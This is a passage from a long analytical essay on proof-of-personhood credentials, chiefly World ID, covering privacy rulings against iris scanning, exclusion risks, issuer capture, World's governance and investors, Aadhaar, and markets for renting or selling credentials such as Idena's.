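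BayLDA ruled in December 2024 that the second step was unlawful without explicit consent. It wrote that the token payments, permanent storage and lack of any way to delete a code gave the impression that World wanted to buy people's iris codes. It ordered World to obtain explicit consent, let people delete their data, and erase the codes and pieces collected through its European subsidiary between 24 July 2023 and 13 December 2024. The penalties for missing every deadline would total €440,000, and BayLDA reserved the right to impose fines as well.

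None of these deadlines starts until the decision becomes final. BayLDA's press release (2024) said that World had already announced a lawsuit. World went to court in Ansbach that month, and DL News reported in 2025 that it could keep scanning while the case continued. Will expected the first hearing about a year later. Damien Kieran, chief privacy officer of Tools for Humanity, said in Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR says German regulator* that the decision was based on old processes that World no longer used. This is a fair reply to the reprimand about whole codes, but the order also covers split codes.

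World's better argument is that deleting an iris code would let someone get a new credential. If a forum banned Mira, she could delete her code, enrol again and return to the forum as a stranger. World told BayLDA that basing the system on consent would defeat its purpose.

BayLDA accepted that World might need to keep the codes of people whom a service had banned. But it objected to World keeping everyone's code for this purpose, saying that doing so placed every user under "general suspicion". Before deleting a code, World could ask the connected services whether they had blocked its owner, and keep the code only if one of them had.

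This might work for bans if every service answered. To avoid revealing where she has accounts, Mira's phone could perhaps prove in zero knowledge that none of her codes was on a blocklist. But even if nobody has banned her, deletion would let her get a new code at the forum while her first account stays open, just as replacing her phone would. Asking members for fresh proofs would limit her to one account at a time, though she could still leave her history behind. Deletion and uniqueness can therefore coexist, but only if the services do more work and accept a weaker limit.

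### Paying people to enrol

World gave many people tokens of its cryptocurrency in return for a scan, and several authorities have held that this undermined their consent. The fullest court ruling on the point is the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others*, delivered on 5 May 2025. According to Makau's *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination* (2025), the tokens were worth about 7,000 Kenyan shillings, or roughly $50 at the time, and World registered more than 350,000 people within a week of its launch in Kenya.

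The Katiba Institute, which campaigns on constitutional rights, and four other organisations brought the case. World's companies replied that the organisations had no standing, that they should have gone to the data protection commissioner first, and that World had submitted the required assessment of the risks to people's data. Justice Roselyne Aburili rejected all three arguments. She found that the companies had processed sensitive data without valid registration or a proper risk assessment, continued after the commissioner told them to restrict the processing, and transferred data abroad without showing that it would be protected.

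She also found that people's consent had not been free, specific or informed. Tokens could be irresistible to vulnerable people who knew little about their rights, and Orb operators had often installed the app and accepted the terms on users' behalf.

The court gave World seven days to erase the data under the commissioner's supervision. It also barred World from collecting more data without an adequate risk assessment or by offering tokens for consent. World could therefore resume collection if it registers, does the assessment and stops paying people. Kenya's commissioner has since confirmed the deletion, according to Biometric Update's *World’s iris biometrics scans launch in one country, undone in another*, and the Katiba Institute welcomed it. The deletion may have left a gap in the uniqueness check, because people whose data was erased could get a second credential from an Orb in another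 country unless World also cancelled their first.

The National Privacy Commission of the Philippines reached a similar conclusion. It ordered World to stop all data processing in the country, in an order dated 23 September 2025 and announced in October, according to BitPinas' *Why the NPC Ordered World to Stop Iris Scans in PH*. BusinessWorld's *Tools for Humanity asked to stop operations* gives the commission's grounds as consent made invalid by "undue influence", a lack of transparency, excessive collection of biometric data and the risk of grave and irreparable injury. BitPinas' *NPC Commissioner Shares Cease-and-Desist Order vs. Tools for Humanity* (2025) explains that the commission used a rule that lets it issue such an order without first hearing the company.

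World's local operator planned to ask the commission to reconsider. Its representative, Ryuji Wolf, said in Daily Tribune's *Tech firm to appeal NPC privacy order* (2025), "We don’t store, sell, or purchase biometric data". The claim about storage is true only if the pieces of an iris code aren't biometric data, a position BayLDA had already rejected. World also warned that the order could deprive millions of Filipinos of protection from scams and identity theft.

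Colombia's regulator likewise found that payment could make consent less free, and that World hadn't explained clearly enough how it would use the data. In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority had taken the narrower step of prohibiting payment for scans. World told BayLDA that nobody had to take part, and under its terms the tokens were a voluntary grant from a separate company.

Payment doesn't always make consent invalid. Volunteers in medical trials get paid, and many would not take part otherwise. It is also hard to say how much is too much, since $50 means far more to some people than to others. The strongest part of the Kenyan ruling doesn't depend on the tokens. If an operator accepts the terms on Mira's behalf, she hasn't consented, whether or not she is paid. Brazil's approach also has the advantage of showing how many people want the credential for its own sake.

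### Is an iris scan necessary?

Even people who consent freely may be giving up more data than is needed to show that they are human. In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ruled that World's collection of face and iris images was "unnecessary and excessive" and ordered World to stop scanning there. The commissioner reasoned that the staff next to the Orb could see that a visitor was human. World had scanned 8,302 people in the city by then.

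There is a good objection to using biometrics to establish that someone is human, but staff cannot tell whether a visitor has already enrolled at an Orb in another country. World needs the iris codes for that, and the question is whether the benefit justifies keeping them. The Philippine commission thought it did not. According to GMA News' *NPC orders Tools for Humanity to stop operations over data privacy concerns*, the commission considered iris scanning "excessive and not necessary" for proving that someone was human.

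BayLDA considered World's interest in preventing repeat enrolment separately from that of the services. World wants to avoid paying the same person twice, and BayLDA thought storing codes temporarily would be enough for that. With a token worth about $2, few people would treat repeated enrolment as a source of income if they had to wait each time. Services have a stronger interest in a lasting limit, because a banned user could wait until the code was deleted and then enrol again.

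Spain's data protection regulator halted World's iris scans in March 2024, after complaints that the company gave people too little information, collected data from minors and did not let users withdraw their consent. About 400,000 people in Spain had already been scanned, in exchange for tokens worth around €80 per person. Spain's National Court rejected World's appeal, holding that the public interest in data protection outweighed the company's private interest.

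World returned in February 2026 with a shop in Barcelona and, it said, a changed system. El Periódico's *World, la empresa que escanea el iris, frena su actividad en España* (2026) reports that World suspended the relaunch four days after the shop opened. The regulator had formally warned it that the plans might break the GDPR. El País reports that World must justify in its risk assessment why the data is necessary and proportionate. The warning applies to the new system with split codes, but it is not a ruling that the system is illegal.

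World has had more success elsewhere in Europe. It quietly resumed scans in Portugal in 2025, after the country suspended them in 2024, and has since launched in Italy. A website that accepts only World ID would therefore treat people differently depending on whether World can operate where they live.

### One account each leaves nothing in reserve

In *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (June 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, argued that people would lose some privacy even if an issuer deleted everything it could, nobody leaked anything and the zero-knowledge proofs worked perfectly.

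Many people keep more than one account at the same service. Mira might post about her work on a forum under her own name and ask about an illness under another. Nobody at her office needs to know the second account exists. If the forum allows only one account per person, she has to discuss both subjects from the same account or give one up. Once she tells one colleague which account is hers, everything she has posted there is linked to her name.

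Limiting Mira to one account on a forum also makes it easier to force her to reveal it. A government might require visa applicants to list their accounts, or an employer might ask to see them. Today Mira can show them a harmless account and not mention her others. If each person can have only one account, whoever asks knows that she has no others on that forum, and that if she refuses, she is hiding her only account there.

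Anyone who forces a user to reveal her secret *s* can use it to compute her codes at every service and, with access to the services' records, find every account she has opened with the credential. A phone that never releases *s* prevents this attack, but an official can still make her unlock the phone and log in.

One reply is Adler and colleagues' suggestion that a service could allow each person several accounts that it cannot link. If the forum allows *k* accounts per person, Mira's phone can compute a separate code for each:

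*P*ᵢ = hash(*s*, "forum", *i*), for *i* = 1, 2, …, *k*

Her phone proves that the account's number, *i*, lies between 1 and the limit, *k*, without revealing *i*, so the forum can't tell which accounts are hers. With *k* = 5, she can use separate accounts for medical questions and work, but an operator with one credential can't run a thousand accounts. The forum can't link a banned account to the same person's other four, so it has to accept that even its worst offenders get five chances each.

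This restores much of what Buterin fears losing, but less of the protection against coercion. Suppose Mira shows an official one account and says she has never used her other four codes. The official can tell her to open four new accounts on the spot. If the forum refuses one because its code has already been used, he knows she lied. He couldn't run this test on an ordinary email service, where people can always open another account.

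Buterin's ideal is a system in which *N* identities cost about *N*² to obtain. If one costs a dollar, five cost 25 dollars and a thousand cost a million. Ordinary people could then afford a spare pseudonym, but a bot operator would find a thousand very expensive. However, someone has to know how many identities Mira already has before charging her for the next. Buterin therefore prefers a world with many kinds of identity, in which no issuer comes close to covering everyone. Adler and colleagues' bounded credentials have a similar effect, since a person with credentials from three issuers can have three accounts. They differ from Buterin mainly in treating this as a weakness to tolerate rather than a goal.

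In practice, each service will probably decide how many accounts to allow per person. Spare accounts make sense on a forum for people with a stigmatised illness, but not in an online poll. The danger is that sites will choose a limit of one because it is simple and makes advertising figures more reliable, even where a limit of five would stop nearly as many bots.

### When websites collect the documents instead

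Websites that have no private way to check their users often ask for a photo of an identity document. This needs no iris database and lets people open as many accounts as the site allows, but it leaves copies of their documents with many companies. On 3 September, McConvey (2026) reported in *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* that criminals were offering more than 170 million scans for sale. The breach had allegedly been traced to IDScan.net, an ID-scanning company.

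If the figure is right, the collection is more than nine times as large as World's count of enrolled people. It would also be more immediately useful to a thief than a set of iris codes. A scan of a driver's licence typically shows a name, address, date of birth and photograph, enough to start a credit application in that person's name. The victim can get a new licence number but can't replace their date of birth or face.

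McConvey says the breach strengthens the case for privacy-preserving digital credentials. This is clearly right for age checks, because a shop that receives only a signed "over 18" answer has no scan to lose. A forum that stores only service-specific pseudonyms is in a similar position.

However, issuers could suffer a similar leak. Credentials reduce the number of companies that hold sensitive records, but the remaining ones become more attractive to attackers. BayLDA made this point about World, which aims to enrol nearly everyone. A bank that has to know its customers' names will still collect them, whatever credential the customers use.

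### People without papers or readable irises

In 2023 the World Bank estimated that about 850 million people had no official identification. It has since lowered that figure to about 800 million, or roughly one person in ten. Many are children whose births nobody registered. By the 2023 estimate, about 3.3 billion people had no government-recognised digital identity they could use for secure transactions online.

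A scheme based on passports or mobile licences excludes most of the first group from the start. It also causes trouble for people whose documents have an out-of-date name or lack a working chip that a phone can read. Refusing photographs of documents, because AI can forge them, makes the scheme more secure but makes it harder for people with older documents to get a credential.

The best argument for biometrics is that they can verify people who have no documents. A refugee who has lost all her papers can still have her irises scanned, and World doesn't ask for a name at the Orb level. But to get a World ID this way, she needs a phone and an Orb close enough to visit, and she must be at least 18.

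Iris scans exclude some people as well. Aniridia, a condition in which most or all of the iris is missing from birth, affects roughly one person in 40,000 to 100,000, or between 80,000 and 200,000 people worldwide. Injuries, some eye operations and involuntary eye movements can also make it hard to capture a usable image. An average error rate makes these people easy to overlook, because a camera that works for 99.9% of visitors may fail the same person at every attempt.

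Wrongful matches would affect many more people in a worldwide system. If World enrolled 8 billion people and the risk of a wrongful refusal rose to 1% by the end of enrollment, the system would turn away around 40 million people who had never enrolled. BayLDA warned that if services came to require World ID, a person refused by mistake could suffer social and economic harm. They would find the mistake hard to challenge, because the system is designed so that nobody can see whose code theirs resembled.

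Accepting several issuers helps with all of these problems. Someone the Orb can't scan may have a passport, and someone without a passport may have neighbours who can vouch for them. Services need another route for people who fail every check, such as a person who can make exceptions. But each exception is also an opening for fraud, so services will be tempted to make the process slow and unpleasant for everyone, including honest people.

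### What 23 people wanted from a credential

Designers have mostly made these trade-offs without asking users. Ide and Sharma (2025) sought users' views in *Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation Balancing Security, Usability, and Trust*. They first compared existing systems, including World ID, BrightID and several government schemes, using documentation and app store reviews. They then interviewed 23 people online about how they would like to obtain and manage a credential, and asked them to sketch and describe their own designs.

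The participants were sceptical, partly because they saw unknown risks in personhood credentials that they didn't see in familiar checks. Their willingness to use one depended on what data they had to provide and what it was for, and they had different standards for finance, health and government services. They also cared whether the issuer was a government or a private company and whether they had to enrol in person. Some thought the credentials could make sites fairer, for example gaming and survey sites where fake users crowd out real ones.

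In their own designs, participants suggested government supervision of issuers, credentials that expire and an interactive visual check during enrolment. They also suggested repeating the biometric check from time to time, so that only the rightful holder could use the credential.

With 23 participants, the study is too small to show how common these views are. Most people have also never used such a credential, so the participants were judging a description. Still, the last suggestion is a problem for designers who want to scan people only once. Regular biometric checks would make it harder for someone else to use Mira's credential, but she would have to show her face or eyes repeatedly.

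## Who could take control of the system or misuse it?

Ide and Sharma's participants cared whether a government or a company would issue their credential. They were right to care, because cryptography protects people against only some kinds of misuse. It can stop an issuer from tracking people across the web, but not from refusing someone a credential or issuing credentials to people who don't exist. Not only the issuer but also a state, company or investor could capture a credential system, meaning control it and use it for its own ends.

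### Inventing people

When Mira enrols, the issuer adds the commitment to her secret to its list. A dishonest issuer could also make up a thousand secrets and add their commitments, which would give it a thousand working credentials, each with its own code at the forum. The forum would accept every proof, because a proof shows only that the code comes from some secret on the list.

Adler and colleagues warn that an issuer could exploit weaknesses in its own system that nobody else has noticed to issue fraudulent credentials. An honest issuer may also become less trustworthy as its staff change. An issuer might create fraudulent credentials for influence or money. A government that runs sockpuppets could give them credentials that readers have learned to trust. In World's system, the holder of an Orb-verified World ID can claim WLD, the project's cryptocurrency, at intervals in eligible countries,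 so an invented person could be used to collect payments. This incentive is not evidence that World has invented anyone.

Unlinkability makes the fraud hard to spot. If outsiders could see where each credential had been used, they might notice that a thousand entries added on the same afternoon had all joined the same forum and done nothing else. The design hides this information because revealing it would also expose Mira. The forum sees a thousand new accounts from one issuer, which may look suspicious, but a popular news story could bring in a thousand real people just as quickly.

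### Counts, audits and sealed devices

If the issuer publishes its list of credentials, anyone can compare its length with the population. A country with 10 million eligible adults and 11 million valid credentials has at least a million too many. But if only 6 million adults have enrolled, the issuer can invent 4 million more before the total looks impossible. World has about 18 million Orb-verified people out of 8 billion people worldwide, so this comparison reveals almost nothing. If an issuer signs credentials instead of listing them, outsiders have to trust the total it reports.

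The total also has to count only verified people. Unchained (2026) reports that World's network has more than 39 million members, but an Orb has verified fewer than half of them.

Enrolment counts for individual devices are more useful for detecting fraud. A scanner that needs three minutes per visitor and operates for ten hours a day can enrol at most 200 people a day, so a count of 5,000 would expose fraud. But if only 100 people visit each day, the issuer can add 100 invented people a day without exceeding the limit, or 36,500 a year from one scanner.

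An auditor could instead choose *m* entries at random and ask to meet the holders. If a share *f* of the list is invented, the chance that the sample contains at least one invented person is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ

If 1% of the entries are invented, a sample of 300 will include at least one about 95% of the time. If 0.1% are invented, the chance falls to 26%. On a list of 18 million, 0.1% is still 18,000 invented people, and an attacker would concentrate them. If he sent them all to a forum with 42,000 real members, he would control 30% of its accounts.

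The auditor also has to find the holders, but an issuer that protects privacy well doesn't know whose entry is whose. The auditor could publish the chosen entries and ask the holders to come forward and prove they have the matching secrets, but some real people would be ill, abroad or uninterested. If 40 of the 300 don't appear, the auditor can't tell how many of them are real people. A dishonest issuer could also hire 40 people to pose as the holders and give them phones containing the secrets.

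An auditor can check what data the issuer keeps and whether one employee can add entries alone. This makes a rogue employee less likely to succeed, but it does little to stop an owner who follows the rules only during the inspection.

Attested hardware makes fraud harder between inspections. Each scanner has a private key in a protected chip and signs the enrolments it performs. The registry accepts only entries signed by an approved device, so somebody with an ordinary laptop can't add people. The chip can also sign a hash of the device's software, which lets outsiders check that the software matches the published code. But if the manufacturer approves the devices, it can also approve a key that doesn't belong to any scanner.

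World's outside operators compare iris codes, but this can't stop an issuer from enrolling invented people, because a made-up code matches nobody. Requiring an independent witness at the enrolment site to sign each entry too would help, because the issuer would then have to corrupt the witness. Ford's pseudonym party takes this idea furthest, since everyone in the room can count the people for themselves.

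### What a state could do to Mira

Adler and colleagues point out that a hostile government could silence credible dissent by limiting who gets a credential, either across the country or only in certain groups. If enrolment requires special hardware, the government could keep the hardware out, or take control of it and use it to control people's credentials. If Mira were denied a credential, she would lose access to sites that require one, and readers might dismiss whatever she posted elsewhere as disinformation because it came without proof that she was a person.

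Officials can revoke Mira's credential only if the issuer's records show which one is hers. British Columbia can cancel a lost credential because it knows who holds each one, and the same knowledge would let a less scrupulous government cancel a dissident's. Without such records, officials can still wait for Mira's credential to expire and refuse to renew it. Short lifetimes make a stolen credential less useful, but they would also give a hostile government more opportunities to exclude her.

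Officials could also demand the issuer's records. These wouldn't contain her codes, but they might show that she had enrolled. In a country where mostly activists want anonymous credentials, a list of people who have them could be dangerous by itself.

Governments should have some power over issuers. Data protection authorities have used that power to stop World from scanning people without valid consent. But a government could also order an issuer to stop scanning in order to keep people quiet, and that order would look much the same as one meant to protect their data.

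### Platforms, employers and phone makers

A platform decides which issuers to accept, and Adler and colleagues worry that it may do so for its own benefit instead of its users'. It could favour an issuer that it owns, or one that offers better terms. Few people suffer if a small forum accepts only one issuer, but a platform with a billion users that does the same may determine which issuers survive.

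Credentials also make a platform's bans harder to escape. This is useful against spammers, but bans become just as hard to escape for people who misunderstood a rule or broke one that was unreasonable. A dishonest service could also use the credential as a pretext for collecting personal information, for instance by telling users to upload an identity document to "re-authenticate".

Employers have a different kind of influence because they could pressure staff to be scanned. In October 2026, World made a check for Zoom video calls generally available to companies. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call*, quotes the first step in World's sales presentation: "We'll set up an Orb at your office". Mira may find it harder to refuse an Orb that her manager has arranged for the office than to walk past one in a shopping centre.

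Even if Mira, her issuer and the forum all agree, the credential still has to work on her phone. Apple and Google control the two main phone operating systems, along with their app stores and built-in wallets. They could reject an issuer's app, limit its access to the phone's protected chip or make their own wallets more convenient. Adler and colleagues suggest pre-installing credential apps to help people who are less comfortable with technology. More people would probably enrol, but whoever chose the app would influence which issuers they used.

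A phone maker could in principle go further and alter the operating system to make proofs without Mira's consent. That would be a serious attack on its own customers. Ordinary commercial favouritism seems much more likely and harder to prove.

### Who runs World?

World splits responsibility between two organisations. Fortune (2023) describes the Worldcoin Foundation, created in 2022, as the project's nonprofit steward, while Tools for Humanity, a for-profit company, kept developing the technology. Blockworks' *Worldchain Token Transparency Filing*, which covers the project up to October 2026, names Altman as the company's chairman and Alex Blania as its chief executive. The Foundation, now called the World Foundation, has four directors and has published the names of three of them.

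World says it will become more decentralised. The Foundation's founding documents provide for a DAO, a decentralised autonomous organisation, which usually lets holders of a token vote on decisions. Biometric Update reports that the directors would have to carry out the DAO's recommendations "with best efforts", subject to their legal duties. But Blockworks reports that the project has no working DAO, so the directors decide. WLD holders have no share in any World company and no claim on its revenue.

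The table shows who does what. It combines the Blockworks filing with an older copy of the white paper posted on World DAO, which is a website and not a governing body, despite its name.

| Function | Who performs it | Independent of Tools for Humanity? |
|---|---|---|
| Storing and comparing the pieces of iris codes | Nethermind and three universities | Yes |
| Holding the patents, brand and other intellectual property | World Foundation | Legally separate |
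| Setting the size of token grants | World Foundation | Legally separate |
| Issuing the Orb credential | Tools for Humanity | No |
| Leading development | Tools for Humanity | No |
| Choosing which countries to concentrate on | Tools for Humanity | No |

The World DAO copy names Tools for Humanity as the issuer of the Orb credential but has no date. Ajay Patel, the company's head of World ID, gave a similar account in February 2026 in Biometric Update's *World ID, Dock deconstruct decentralized identity model for age of bots*. He described a protocol with separate issuers, wallets and services, and called the iris check the method that Tools for Humanity uses within it. Other issuers could join. For now, World has given outsiders the job of detecting duplicates but kept the job of issuing Orb credentials, which matters most for creating credentials for people who don't exist.

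The two organisations also depend on each other for money. A related company sells WLD from the treasury to pay for operations, research and the manufacture of Orbs. Crowdfund Insider's *World Foundation Remains Focused on Building WLD-Native Economy Across World Protocol* reports that the Foundation transferred 93.7 million WLD to Tools for Humanity for completing project milestones. At the July 2026 price of $0.36, that would be about $34 million. A foundation can supervise a company it pays, but it will struggle to replace that company if nobody else can do the work.

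Altman's two jobs create another conflict of interest, as Torpey points out. He runs OpenAI, whose Sora 2 video app filled with realistic fake videos of him soon after its launch in September 2025, and he chairs a company that sells a way to detect fakes. This conflict doesn't show that World ID works badly, and other companies would make convincing fakes if OpenAI stopped. The more practical danger is that OpenAI could favour World ID over competing credentials in its own products. Users would have trouble telling whether OpenAI chose World ID because it was the best option or because its chief executive helped to create it.

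Some investors also have interests in both companies. According to a press release carried by AAP (2026), Eightco held about 302 million WLD in July 2026, worth roughly $109 million, and had an indirect investment of $90 million in OpenAI.

### How World changed its plan

World's founders first presented it as a possible way to pay everyone a universal basic income in its token. In June 2026, Tools for Humanity published "The Simple Plan", which doesn't mention this goal. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* describes a new focus on selling security to companies. Apps will pay fees to verify people, who won't be charged. Tools for Humanity will concentrate on the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and scale back in most other markets.

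The company also laid off some of its roughly 500 employees, saying it needed a strategic reset. TechSpot's *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* (2026) cites a Business Insider report that employees learned of the cuts from an internal email. Biometric Update adds that World had struggled to show it could earn revenue, despite a $2.5 billion valuation and backing from Andreessen Horowitz, Bain Capital and Khosla Ventures.

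None of this breaks a cryptographic promise. A company that runs out of money can't maintain its Orbs, and charging businesses is more sustainable than selling tokens to investors. But many people enrolled when World was offering them something different, and they had no vote on the change. The retreat also affects who can join. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports that World's strongest proof still requires an Orb, so Mira may be able to download the app in a country where she can't get that proof.

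Apps will have to pay the fees in WLD, which should increase demand for the token if many of them sign up. By 6 October 2026, the Foundation had not announced that it had started charging the fees. Once it starts, World will earn more if services ask for proof more often, including where they don't need it. But paying customers may also make World more careful, since a bank that discovered thousands of fake people would probably leave.

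It is hard to tell so far how much independent demand there is. In October, World listed five "design partners" for the Zoom product: Bain Capital, OpenExchange, Outtake, Pantera Capital and VanEck Funds. Torpey noticed that two of them had links to buyers of WLD. Bain Capital's crypto arm bought tokens in a $135 million sale in May 2025 and again in a $52.5 million sale that Pantera led in July 2026. The Next Web's *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale as proof-of-human demand accelerates* says the July buyers can't sell those tokens for 12 months, so they have a reason to want World to look successful in the meantime.

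World's own announcements show the overlap between its investors and the firms using its product. This isn't improper, since investors often try the products of companies they fund. But an investor's use of the product is weaker evidence of demand than use by a bank that holds none of World's tokens. Roberts (2026), in Fortune's *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, writes that big financial firms are adopting the technology. Torpey is more cautious and cites The Block's report that no bank was named as a customer.

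### How Aadhaar spread

India's Aadhaar programme shows how a government can expand the purpose of a credential. The state takes a resident's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph, checks them against the records of everyone already enrolled and issues a 12-digit number. Aadhaar relies on the same kind of uniqueness check as a personhood credential, but it isn't one, because the number identifies its holder.

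India began issuing Aadhaar numbers in 2010, largely to stop people from collecting welfare under several names, and enrolment was officially voluntary. Government bodies then asked for Aadhaar in more and more places. In 2017, the government required it for income tax returns and told people to link it to their bank accounts and mobile phone numbers. By then the government had already done the expensive work of enrolling more than a billion people, so it needed only a new rule for each new use.

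In September 2018, India's Supreme Court upheld the Aadhaar programme by four votes to one but limited its uses. The state could still require Aadhaar for welfare benefits and tax. Banks could no longer insist on it for opening an account, and phone companies couldn't insist on it either. Adler and colleagues cite the limit on banks as a possible precedent for personhood credentials. The court also struck down a provision that let private companies use Aadhaar checks on the basis of a contract, and ordered the authorities to keep records of checks for six months instead of five years.

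In 2019, India's Parliament again allowed banks and phone companies to verify customers through Aadhaar if the customers agreed. In January 2025, the government issued rules that let other private companies apply to use Aadhaar checks for services in the public interest. The government therefore also chooses which businesses may use the credential, and Adler and colleagues warn that an issuer could abuse this power.

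The ruling gave people real protection, and it is the best evidence that courts can limit such a system after it has become nearly universal. But it came eight years after India issued the first Aadhaar numbers, and lawmakers weakened it within a year. People are also less free to refuse an Aadhaar check if it takes a minute and the alternative takes a week.

### How far the safeguards go

Supporters of personhood credentials propose several safeguards against capture, including rival issuers, which Adler and colleagues and Buterin both recommend. World already has competitors, such as the Holonym Foundation (2026), which offers a check that reads the chip in a passport, either free for three months or for $3 a year.

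Competing issuers would help Mira if World refused her or changed its purpose again, provided the platforms accepted more than one issuer. They would help less if her own government refused her a passport, since she would lose access to every issuer that relies on one. Competition also doesn't stop an issuer from giving out false credentials, and a forum that accepts five issuers is exposed to the least honest of them.

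Tiago Sada, World's chief product officer, says in Roberts's article that "everything is open source and auditable." That is an exaggeration, since the public can't look up the name of the Foundation's fourth director. World has, however, published several important programs, and it offers the Orb's design under its own "Responsible Use License". The toolkit for phone proofs that McConvey describes is also open source. Independent experts can search this code for mistakes and back doors, which is a good reason to prefer it to secret code. But they can't learn from it how many entries on the list are real people, or what the owners will do next year.

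Legal limits on when anyone may demand a credential would address the power of platforms and employers more directly. Adler and colleagues ask whether a service that can't require government ID should also be barred from requiring a personhood credential issued by a government. It probably should be, since the service could otherwise use the credential to get around the existing rule. The law could also require services to offer an alternative to people who refuse. But a law gives little protection against a government that can amend it, and limiting demands for credentials doesn't stop anyone from issuing them to invented people.

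Finally, Adler and colleagues suggest a right to be forgotten for people who no longer trust their issuer. Someone who enrolled with World for a basic income and doesn't want to be part of an office security product could then have her data deleted. She would still need another credential wherever services required one. India's 2019 law gives a narrow version of this right to people who enrolled as children. They can cancel their Aadhaar number within six months of turning 18, but the tax and welfare offices may still ask them for one.

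## Can credentials be rented, sold or stolen?

The central weakness of proof of personhood is that a credential shows that someone enrolled, but not that they are the one using it now. Even an honest issuer that enrols only real people can't control what they do with their credentials afterwards. Mira could pass every check and then let somebody else use her credential. The forum would get a valid proof and a new code, exactly as if she had signed up herself.

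In August 2024, soon after Adler and colleagues published their proposal, van Deventer (2024) described a "PHC farm" on a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. People in such a farm would keep authenticating with their personhood credentials on behalf of an AI, much as workers in CAPTCHA farms solve puzzles for programs. Onofri (2024) replied that giving a credential to the right person is a separate problem from knowing who later presents it. He compared this to a criminal case in which investigators have tied a computer to the crime but still have to prove who was using it.

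Mira's credential could end up working for somebody else in several ways. She might sell access to it for a single payment, or rent it out, keeping the credential but letting someone act under it for as long as they pay. A partner, employer or official might force her to hand it over. A thief might take control of her phone without her knowing. Or she might enrol on behalf of another person, who controls the credential from the start, and she may not know that she has one. In the Kenyan case, Orb operators often accepted the terms for people, which suggests how little someone can understand about a credential issued in their name.

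Theft, sale and rental call for different defences because the credential holder's interests differ in each case. A holder whose credential is stolen wants it back and will help the issuer. Someone who sold theirs may want it back once they have spent the money. Someone who rents theirs out is content with the arrangement and will turn up for any later check needed to keep the payments coming.

### Markets for older checks

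Adler and colleagues write that malicious actors would find it difficult to obtain many personhood credentials. That claim calls for caution because people have built a market around almost every older check. Porcelli notes that by 2010, workers were solving CAPTCHAs for as little as a dollar per thousand. That price is dated, and programs can now do much of the work.

Phone checks led to a trade in already verified accounts. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, cite research on merchants who registered 10–20% of all Twitter accounts later flagged as spam. The trade brought in $127,000–$459,000 in ten months.

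Ordinary accounts are still cheap. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack*, a security firm's survey of account sellers, lists a shop selling Gmail accounts from about $1.37. Fortune (2026) reports that during the football World Cup, researchers found more than 12 million compromised streaming accounts on the dark web, which could sell for nearly $220 million in total, or about $18 each. Biometric Update reported in January 2026 that criminals could also buy a stolen identity, including a scan of someone's ID, a matching selfie and personal data, for about the price of a takeaway meal.

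These are mostly asking prices, and nobody knows how many of the accounts work. A personhood credential ought to cost more than any of them, because a seller can register a hundred email addresses but needs a new person for every credential. How much more depends on what those people would charge.

### World IDs for sale

The first reports came before World officially launched. In May 2023, Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* described claims that fraudsters were buying iris scans to register with the project and collect its free tokens. The project didn't operate in China, but according to CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges*, the Chinese publication BlockBeats had found people there paying as little as $30 for a scan of someone in Cambodia, Kenya or elsewhere.

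The company told Gizmodo that the main concern was verified World IDs sold through third-party black-market apps. If so, the Orb had correctly verified living people who had not enrolled before, and those people had then passed their accounts to strangers.

In September 2024, World launched Face Auth, which compares a selfie taken on the user's phone with the pictures the Orb took at enrolment, according to FXStreet (2024). A buyer with a different face should fail this check.

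Reports of a black market in verified accounts have continued. Crypto News Navigator's *WLD Scams Are Spiking as Worldcoin Hits Twenty-Five Million Users* says the blockchain investigator ZachXBT found escrow websites selling such accounts for as little as $0.50 in April 2026. EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project* recounts his argument, also from 2026, that this trade had weakened Worldcoin's original purpose.

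That figure is weak evidence because it comes second-hand from a site hostile to the project, and an advertised price doesn't show that anyone received a working account. The cheapest accounts may also have passed a weaker check than the Orb, or someone may have already claimed their tokens. The reports support the claim that people have offered World IDs for sale at prices a spammer could afford, but not that the price fell from $30 to $0.50 in three years.

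### What happened at Idena

Much better evidence comes from Idena, a blockchain network launched in August 2019 with the promise of one account, one vote and one share of the rewards for every human. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) covers the network from its launch to a crisis in May 2022.

Idena used puzzles instead of a bodily check. Every one to three weeks, all members had to log in at the same moment and solve six puzzles in two minutes. For each one, they had to pick the arrangement of pictures that told a sensible story, which programs couldn't reliably do at the time. The fixed time had the same purpose as the locked doors at Ford's pseudonym parties. It kept each person to one account, or two or three at most.

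The designers also tried to deter people from selling their accounts. The network locked up 20% of everything an account earned, and anyone with the account's key could withdraw this money, but doing so destroyed the account. A seller who kept a copy of the key could therefore take the buyer's payment, then withdraw the locked funds and destroy the account. A buyer would also have needed somebody to solve the puzzles every few weeks. According to the study, these measures discouraged sales.

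Idena's scheduled puzzles didn't stop people from renting out accounts. Operators recruited members, held the keys to their accounts, paid them a small sum at most to solve the puzzles, and kept the rewards. In December 2020, one Russian operator told Idena's team that he had found more than 500 people willing to take part or recruit others.

The business worked because rewards were higher than local wages. Between January 2020 and May 2022, an account earned between $1.60 and $98 per round, with a median of $14. A round took at most about half an hour, which was worth about $1.09 in Russia and $0.36 in Indonesia at the median wages that Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate. At the median reward, an operator could pay these wages and keep more than 90% of the reward. Even at the lowest reward, an operator in Russia would have kept about 50 cents.

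At first nobody could count these accounts, because they looked like those of independent members. In March 2021, Idena let members form open pools, in which many accounts shared one computer instead of each needing its own. This saved operators money, which gave them a reason to reveal which accounts belonged together. Members could join a pool without giving up their keys, but many operators evidently held their members' keys anyway.

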